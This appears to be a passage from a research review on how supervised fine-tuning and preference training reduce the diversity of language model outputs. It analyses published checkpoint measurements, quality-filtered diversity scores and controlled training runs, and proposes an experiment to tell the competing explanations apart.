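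Lake and colleagues also found that the base model could closely imitate the chat model when its prompt included the chat model's answers to similar questions and a summary of the answer they wanted. On LIMA-OE, the closest of five base answers then had an average similarity of 0.33 to the chat model's answer, compared with 0.34 between the chat model's own answers. They conclude that post-training selects from what the base model can already write. The comparison favors the base model, because it uses the best of five attempts for the base model and an average for the chat model.

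Meta published no SFT checkpoint for Llama 2, so these measurements don't show whether the move to longer, two-sided answers happened during SFT or RLHF.

### Counting only the correct answers

When a program can check the answers, researchers can remove the wrong ones and measure diversity again. Karouzos and colleagues did this for the Olmo 3 checkpoints on six tasks. They calculated the mean pairwise distance among all 16 answers to a question, $D_a$, and among the correct answers only, $D_c$. The share of the loss that persists among correct answers is

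$$\frac{D_c^{\text{base}}-D_c^{\text{final}}}{D_a^{\text{base}}-D_a^{\text{final}}}$$

On GSM8K, the distance among all answers fell from 0.172 in the base model to 0.051 in the final Think model, a drop of 0.121. Among correct answers, it fell from 0.135 to 0.050, a drop of 0.085. About 70% of the loss therefore remains when wrong answers are excluded, and the other 30% reflects the variety of the base model's mistakes.

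Karouzos and colleagues report one share for most tasks and a range for mathematics, without dividing the loss between stages. Their scores for individual checkpoints give noticeably different results:

| Task | Share they report | Share worked out from the checkpoint scores |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 83% | 91% to 95% |
| Mathematics (three tasks) | 57% to 64% | 60% to 71% |
| MBPP | 38% | 62% to 65% |
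| HumanEval | Under 10% | About 10% (Instruct) |

The ranges cover the final Think and Instruct models and, for mathematics, the three tasks. The largest discrepancy is on MBPP, where the two shares may have been swapped. In the Instruct model, 62% of the MBPP loss persists among correct answers and 38% disappears, so the reported 38% matches the share due to errors. If the checkpoint scores are right, most of the loss on five of the six tasks is narrowing among correct answers.

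The checkpoint scores also show how much of the loss occurs at each stage. These are the changes averaged over the five tasks other than HumanEval, as percentages of the base model's score on the same measure. Instruct's SFT stage is compared with Think SFT, the checkpoint it started from.

| Stage | All answers | Correct answers only |
|---|---|---|
| Think SFT | −57% | −54% |
| Think DPO | −2% | −2% |
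| Think RL | +4% | +4% |
| Instruct SFT | +18% | +20% |
| Instruct DPO | −14% | −13% |
| Instruct RL | −7% | −7% |

Removing wrong answers barely changes each stage's share of the diversity loss. Think SFT still accounts for by far the largest drop, so that drop is unlikely to come only from correcting mistakes. Instruct SFT also raised diversity among correct answers, so the variety it restored on these tasks wasn't mainly error.

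HumanEval is the exception. The base model's programs had a mean distance of 0.411, compared with 0.123 for its correct programs. Across all programs, diversity fell by 73% between the base model and Instruct SFT, then by another 4% at DPO. Among correct programs, each step removed about 11%. The much larger loss at SFT than at DPO therefore came almost entirely from wrong programs.

The correct-only comparison has two weaknesses:

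- A question contributes only if the model answered it correctly at least twice. The base model solved only 23% of the geometry problems, so its score covers an easier set of questions than the later checkpoints' scores do. Easy problems may have fewer different solutions, in which case the comparison underestimates the narrowing.
- On IFEval, "correct" means that an answer meets the stated constraints. A rambling answer of the right format still passes. Leaving IFEval out, however, gives much the same division, with a loss of 58% among correct answers at Think SFT.

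Even among correct programs, the result depends on how diversity is measured. Karouzos and colleagues also compared the structure of correct programs using their syntax trees. On MBPP, this structural diversity fell from 0.93 in the base model to 0.53 at Think SFT, then rose to 0.61 at DPO. It also rose at DPO in the Instruct lineage, from 0.68 to 0.78, while the text embeddings of the same model's correct programs became more alike.

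### Diversity above a quality bar

Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, extended quality filtering to tasks with no single correct answer. They used base, SFT, DPO and RL models from the Llama 2, Tulu 2, Llama 3.1 and Tulu 3 families, at sizes from 7B to 70B.

The coding test has 108 prompts that describe a function's inputs but not what the function should do. Each model wrote 32 programs per prompt. A program counts as valid if it runs without an error and returns something on every test input. Two valid programs count as the same if they give identical outputs on all the test inputs, even if their code differs.

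They call the resulting score effective semantic diversity. For each pair of programs, it gives 0 if both are invalid or if both are valid and do the same thing, and 1 otherwise. If $v$ is the share of valid programs and $s$ is the chance that two valid programs do the same thing, the average score is

$$1-(1-v)^2-v^2s$$

Suppose half of an SFT model's programs are valid and 10% of valid pairs are duplicates. Its score is about 0.73. If preference training raises the valid share to 80% and the duplicate share to 30%, the score rises to 0.77 because the increase in valid programs outweighs the increase in repetition.

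Invalid programs can still raise the score, because the formula counts a pair with one valid and one invalid program as different. A model whose valid programs are all identical scores 0.5 if half its programs are invalid and 0 if none are.

The creative writing test used 100 story prompts, and a language model judged quality and similarity. A pair's score is the product of the two quality ratings and the difference between the stories. Two stories each rated 0.4 that differ by 0.6 score about 0.10, while two each rated 0.9 that differ by 0.3 score about 0.24.

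The table gives the changes as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages, divided by the standard deviation. Shypula and colleagues treat values above 0.8 or below -0.8 as large.

| Comparison | Code, all outputs | Code, effective diversity | Stories, all outputs | Stories, effective diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base to SFT | −0.42 (not significant) | +1.36 | −2.61 | +1.66 |
| SFT to DPO | −1.52 | +0.39 (not significant) | −1.61 | +0.96 |
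| SFT to RL | −2.29 | +2.49 | −4.67 | +2.76 |

The "all outputs" columns use embedding distance for code and the judge's ratings of difference for stories. The RL models in the last row had already been through DPO, so that row shows the combined effect of both stages.

Every loss in the table becomes a gain after accounting for quality. SFT models are better than base models for producing a large collection of different usable programs or stories, and preference-trained models are usually better than SFT models.

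When Shypula and colleagues compared only valid programs, the preference-trained models produced more duplicates than the SFT models (*d* = −1.31 for diversity, and −3.12 for the RL models alone). The programs had no set goal, so none of these duplicates came from converging on a correct answer. Preference training narrowed the range of working programs, but it raised the success rate enough that measured diversity still increased overall.

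That comparison starts at SFT, so it can't show whether SFT had already reduced the diversity of valid programs. The unfiltered code scores show no significant loss at SFT, which is unusual among the results for these families. Base models write so many broken programs that we would expect a loss at that stage. One possible reason for its absence is that the embedding model gives broken and working code similar embeddings.

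### Length and the chat template

Karouzos and colleagues conclude that output length doesn't explain their diversity results. They averaged length and diversity over all 13 checkpoints for each task and found no consistent relationship between the two. Answers to GSM8K and TruthfulQA are about equally long, at 137 and 142 words, but their mean distances are 0.128 and 0.262.

This comparison can't settle the question, because responses to mathematics problems and to questions about misconceptions would differ in diversity whatever their length. A better test would compare checkpoints on the same task with responses of the same length. Khoriaty and colleagues cut OLMo 2 7B's responses to matching lengths, and SFT still removed the most diversity.

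The chat template is harder to rule out. Peeperkorn and colleagues gave the finished models in five families the same story premises in two ways. One prompt used the chat template and asked for a story, and the other was the plain completion prompt they used for the base models.

The chat prompt produced less diverse stories than the completion prompt. The difference was significant (p < 0.01) on every per-prompt measure in every model family, except the word-sequence version of the Vendi Score on Llama 3.1 8B. Peeperkorn and colleagues had expected this because the chat template is part of the training data. The model learned its assistant responses with the template's markers present, so a prompt without them is less like its training data.

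The finished models were still less diverse than their base models when both received the completion prompt (p < 0.001 on every per-prompt measure). Format therefore accounts for only part of the measured loss, at least for stories.

Karouzos and colleagues also cite *The Price of Format* (Yun, An and colleagues, 2025) for the finding that chat templates cause diversity collapse. This supports the general effect, but measuring how much of it arises at each training stage requires testing each checkpoint with and without the template. Peeperkorn and colleagues made that comparison only for finished models, so their results don't show how much of the apparent SFT loss comes from the template.

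### Narrowing where no answer is wrong

Models with the same accuracy can differ in diversity, which suggests that error isn't the main explanation for the loss. Karouzos and colleagues found this when comparing two Olmo 3 models on algebra. One was the RL-Zero mathematics model, which had no SFT or DPO, and the other was the final Think model with its written reasoning suppressed. Both were right about 49% of the time, but the mean distance between correct answers was 0.119 for RL-Zero and 0.055 for Think. RL-Zero's extra variety was useful, since taking the most common of 16 answers raised its accuracy by 15 points, compared with 7 points for Think. The comparison is imperfect because suppressing Think's reasoning puts it in an unfamiliar situation.

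On summaries of Reddit posts, Think SFT removed 53% of the base model's diversity, but the rate at which a judge preferred the model's summaries to the reference ones rose only from 26% to 32%. Better quality is therefore a weak explanation for such a large loss, although the judge may have marked down the base and SFT models for different faults.

Stories are the clearest test because an unusual plot or opening isn't a mistake. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse*, a 2026 ICML workshop paper, examines the emotional arc (how the mood changes over the story) and the type of opening, two features that ordinary diversity measures may miss. Both became less varied after post-training, even with methods designed to preserve diversity.

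This is a problem for the quality-control explanation, since a model can write well without giving its stories the same emotional shape. It also suggests that lexical and embedding measures can miss a loss of diversity, because stories with different characters, settings and vocabulary may all move from despair to hope.

The workshop paper's preliminary diagnosis is that training exploits and amplifies implicit signals in the preferences. For example, if raters slightly favour hopeful endings, a model can earn more reward by giving every story a hopeful ending. If this is right, some of the narrowing happens during preference training, in a form that embedding distance may largely miss.

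## What controlled training runs add

Better scoring shows how much variety a training stage removes, but not which part of the stage is responsible, because the objective, the data, the number of training steps and the starting model all change together. None of the published sequences apply DPO to a base model. The Olmo 3 RL-Zero models skip SFT, but they use reinforcement learning rather than DPO. Klypa and Cherednichenko varied the data and the loss in SFT but did no preference training afterwards.

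Researchers can separate these causes by training their own models and changing one thing at a time, but few have measured diversity while doing so.

### The same preferences after different SFT data

A few months before their study of Olmo 3, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras trained Llama 3.1 8B from its base model to test how well training on one kind of text carries over to another (*An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, 2026). In the summarization test, the source was Reddit posts with human comparisons of summaries, and the target was CNN/DailyMail news articles with human-written summaries but no comparisons.

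They ran SFT on Reddit summaries, news summaries or both, and then trained on the Reddit comparisons with DPO, with PPO (the reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF) or with one of three other methods:

- GRPO works like PPO, but samples a group of responses to each prompt and rewards each one relative to the group's average.
- KTO splits the pairs up and learns from single responses labelled desirable or undesirable.
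- ORPO adds the SFT loss on the preferred response to a term that raises its odds over the rejected one, and needs no reference model.

In a fourth setting, another language model wrote the news summaries for SFT, and both stages used this synthetic data. The table gives the mean pairwise distance between 16 summaries sampled at temperature 1 for the same news article, averaged over 500 articles.

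| SFT data | SFT only | PPO | GRPO | DPO | KTO | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 0.46 | 0.21 | 0.35 | 0.24 | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| News | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Reddit and news | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| News, synthetic | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.08 |

After SFT on Reddit, preference training removed between 11% (KTO) and 54% (PPO) of the remaining diversity. The methods had the same starting point and used the same comparisons, so neither can explain why their results differed. After SFT on news, the same methods and comparisons removed none. The amount of diversity a preference objective removes can therefore depend heavily on the data used for SFT.

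That doesn't mean that preference training is harmless after the right SFT. DPO, KTO and ORPO seem to have hardly changed the news-trained model, so they would have had little effect on its diversity either. A judge model compared the news-trained model's summaries with human ones, and none of the three methods moved the win rate by much more than two points on either kind of text. When Karouzos and colleagues added a round of Reddit SFT between news SFT and DPO, the final win rate on Reddit posts was 92% instead of 68%, but they didn't report diversity for that run. They also trained Olmo 3 7B, where DPO after news SFT raised the Reddit win rate from 40% to 91%. They measured diversity only for Llama, so we don't know whether DPO reduced diversity in a model it clearly changed.

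The PPO and GRPO runs provide better evidence. PPO raised the news-trained model's win rate on news by about 5 points and GRPO raised it by about 8, and neither reduced the model's diversity there. But the preference data covered Reddit posts, and diversity was measured only on news articles, so any loss of diversity on Reddit posts would have gone unnoticed.

Some of the diversity that preference training removed from the Reddit SFT model, which scored 0.46, was probably bad summarizing. That model had never trained on news summaries, and the judge preferred its summaries to the human ones only 36% of the time, compared with 55% for the news-trained model. But better quality doesn't explain all of the loss, because KTO raised the win rate to 51% and lost 11% of the diversity, while DPO raised it to 58% and lost 48%.

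Even this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the objective, since Karouzos and colleagues used a learning rate for KTO about a twelfth of the rate for DPO. They also give no diversity score for the base model, so the table can't show whether SFT or preference training removed more diversity overall.

### The same articles with a different author

The two news-only SFT runs come close to the comparison missing from Olmo 3, in which only the source of the responses changes and the base model and prompts stay the same. The SFT model scored 0.30 when trained on human-written summaries and 0.07 when trained on summaries written by Llama 3.3 70B Instruct.

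The models trained on synthetic data also reproduced a pattern from their teacher's summaries. Karouzos and colleagues found that about 10% of these models' summaries opened with "The article discusses" and went on to what the author argued or recommended, as did 10.5% of the teacher's own. The rate was about 0.2% in human summaries and those from Reddit-trained models.

This is strong evidence that the choice of SFT data can determine how much diversity remains after SFT. The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of having one author instead of many, because the synthetic set also had up to three summaries per article, which meant more training steps. The teacher had itself been through preference training, so the narrow style it passed on through SFT may partly come from that training.

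In the synthetic setting, PPO and GRPO ended with diversity scores of 0.22 and 0.25, and Karouzos and colleagues say that these methods "retain" diversity better than the others. The description of the setting implies that both started from the synthetic SFT model, which scores 0.07. If so, they more than tripled its diversity. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the result to training on the model's own samples and to the KL penalty, which keeps the model near the reference model. But a penalty for moving away from a model that scores 0.07 can't explain a rise to 0.25.

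### Four objectives from one SFT checkpoint

If the objective were the main cause, the methods should rank in roughly the same order whenever researchers compare them. Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, a student workshop paper, provide a second ranking. They started from one SFT version of LLaMA 7B, trained on the AlpacaFarm instruction data, and applied PPO, DPO, ORPO and KTO to the same mixture of general and safety preferences. They then sampled 16 responses per prompt at temperature 1. These are the semantic diversity scores, based on embeddings:

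| Prompts | SFT | PPO | DPO | ORPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm test set | 0.258 | 0.264 | 0.246 | 0.260 | 0.216 |
| AlpacaEval | 0.288 | 0.302 | 0.261 | 0.308 | 0.195 |
| Sequential instructions | 0.211 | 0.209 | 0.188 | 0.212 | 0.202 |
| Reddit summaries | 0.370 | 0.340 | 0.362 | 0.375 | 0.346 |
| **Average** | **0.282** | **0.279** | **0.264** | **0.289** | **0.240** |

Janiak and colleagues write that every method except ORPO reduced diversity. But PPO reduced it on only two of the four prompt sets, and its average diversity score is within about 1% of the SFT model's. DPO lowered the score on all four sets, by 6% on average. KTO lowered the average by 15%, though more than half of that drop comes from AlpacaEval.

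The paper's main diversity score, which combines embeddings with measures of wording and entailment, is almost the same for all the methods. On the AlpacaFarm test set it ranges from 0.459 for KTO to 0.485 for ORPO, with SFT at 0.469. The combined scores don't equal the averages of the separate scores in the appendix, so the separate scores are easier to interpret.

The ranking is nearly the reverse of the one that Karouzos and colleagues found after Reddit SFT, where PPO removed the most diversity and KTO the least. Differences in training settings may explain this. Janiak and colleagues trained with KTO for five passes through the data instead of one, and used a KL penalty of 0.4 for PPO instead of 0.1. The stronger penalty might have protected diversity, although Kirk and colleagues found the opposite when they raised theirs. The models, data and tasks also differ. The choice of objective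 alone doesn't reliably predict how much diversity a run will remove.

### Changing only the variety of the SFT data

In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, Springer, Advani and colleagues test the data view more cleanly. They started with SimpleStories, a set of short stories written by GPT-4o-mini and labeled by topic and persona (the kind of narrator). From it they built six training sets of about 200,000 stories each. Three covered 5, 14 or 48 topics in equal proportions, and the other three covered 8, 12 or 23 personas. They fine-tuned a 2.5-billion-parameter model on each set, then used a judge model to label the topics or personas of the stories that each fine-tuned model generated.

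With ordinary SFT, the spread of topics and personas in the output followed the spread in the training data. The objective, starting model and number of examples stayed the same, so the variety of the data must have caused the difference. One model wrote all the stories, so a single teacher can produce broader or narrower SFT data depending on what it writes about. This complicates the advice to use several teachers.

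The main experiment tests whether a model's output must become as narrow as its SFT data. Springer and colleagues pretrained models of three sizes and fine-tuned them on the Tülu 3 SFT data. They then sampled stories beginning "Once upon a time" and had the judge label each story with one word for each of eight attributes, such as location, genre and the main character's name. The score is the entropy of these labels, averaged over the attributes.

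They also trained "annotation-anchored" versions. In pretraining, each passage was preceded by short tags describing features such as its topic, setting and characters. In SFT, similar tags came between the prompt and the response, but the model was given almost no training on the tags themselves. It therefore learned to write responses that fit given tags, while the way it chose tags stayed close to what it had learned in pretraining. When generating, it wrote its own tags before the response.

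| Model size | Base | Ordinary SFT | Anchored SFT | Share of the loss avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 8.24 | 6.86 | 7.87 | 73% |
| 1B | 8.47 | 6.64 | 7.67 | 56% |
| 2.5B | 8.56 | 6.88 | 8.30 | 85% |

If these scores are in bits, ordinary SFT cut the effective number of different labels at 2.5B to about a third. Anchoring used the same SFT responses but avoided most of that loss, and average accuracy on a set of reasoning and knowledge benchmarks was almost unchanged (62.3% against 62.4%). Narrow data therefore lead to narrow output mainly when training also teaches the model *what* to write about.

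In these models, the diversity lost in ordinary SFT rose from 1.38 at 0.6B to 1.83 at 1B but was 1.68 at 2.5B, so it didn't grow steadily with scale. Springer and colleagues also found that diversity fell as the number of SFT examples grew. A developer's SFT stage could therefore remove more diversity than its DPO stage because it uses more examples. None of these models went through preference training, so the results can't show how the two stages compare.

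### An experiment that could separate the views

A decisive experiment would start from one base model and combine each of two SFT datasets, one narrow and one broad, with each of two preference datasets that differ in the same way. It would also train the base model on each of the four datasets alone, giving eight trained conditions plus the base model. With three random seeds, it would take 24 training runs (6 SFT and 18 preference), fewer than the 27 conditions that Karouzos and colleagues trained for summarization on Llama alone.

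The narrow and broad datasets should have the same prompts, the same number of responses per prompt and equally long responses, so that they differ only in how varied the responses are. Several responses per prompt would limit the pull towards a single example, a pull that *SED-SFT* (2026) also attributes to the SFT loss. The same texts can be used for both SFT and DPO. *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (2026) describes such a set-up, which uses human-written texts as the SFT examples and as the preferred responses in DPO.

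Earlier studies have used parts of this design. *Fixing It in Post* (2025) fine-tuned Llama models on three SFT mixtures and applied DPO to each, but compared performance rather than diversity. *What pass@k Cannot Measure* (2026) shows the value of repeating runs with different seeds. It trained a model on school mathematics with GRPO and with RFT, a form of training on the model's own answers, using three seeds for each. GRPO lowered diversity and RFT raised it, and from step 75 the ranges across seeds no longer overlapped.

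The three views predict different results. In this table, the base model scores 100 and the other numbers are invented. Under the preference view, preference training keeps 50% of the diversity in the model it starts from, and SFT keeps 90%. Under the SFT view, the percentages are swapped. Under the data view, a model scores 50 if either stage used narrow data and 90 if neither did.

| SFT data | Preference data | Preference view | SFT view | Data view |
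|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | None | 90 | 50 | 50 |
| Broad | None | 90 | 50 | 90 |
| None | Narrow | 50 | 90 | 50 |
| None | Broad | 50 | 90 | 90 |
| Narrow | Narrow | 45 | 45 | 50 |
| Narrow | Broad | 45 | 45 | 50 |
| Broad | Narrow | 45 | 45 | 50 |
| Broad | Broad | 45 | 45 | 90 |

The preference and SFT views predict the same score for every model that goes through both stages, so telling them apart requires models that skip a stage. The data view's predictions differ most from the others when both datasets are broad. The Olmo 3 results also raise the possibility that DPO reduces every model's diversity to a similarly low level. All the preference-trained models would then score about the same, and only the SFT-only models' scores would reflect their data.

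The researchers would have to score every model with the same prompts, template and sampling settings, and check the quality of the responses. They should also measure how much each run changed the model. Otherwise, they could mistake a DPO run that had barely any effect for one that preserves diversity.

Quality matters most for the runs without SFT, because a model that answers badly could look diverse for the same reasons that a base model does. *DiaTool-DPO* (2025), which studies models that call software tools, reports that skipping SFT made an 8B model much worse on all but one metric. In *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026), however, DPO alone came within half a point of SFT alone on paraphrase detection (89.5% against 89.9% accuracy).

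The runs without SFT already exist for summarization. Karouzos and colleagues trained Llama with DPO directly from the base model, and its win rate on Reddit posts was 85%, compared with 90% when Reddit SFT came first. Its summaries are good enough for a diversity score to be meaningful, but the published diversity results don't include this model.
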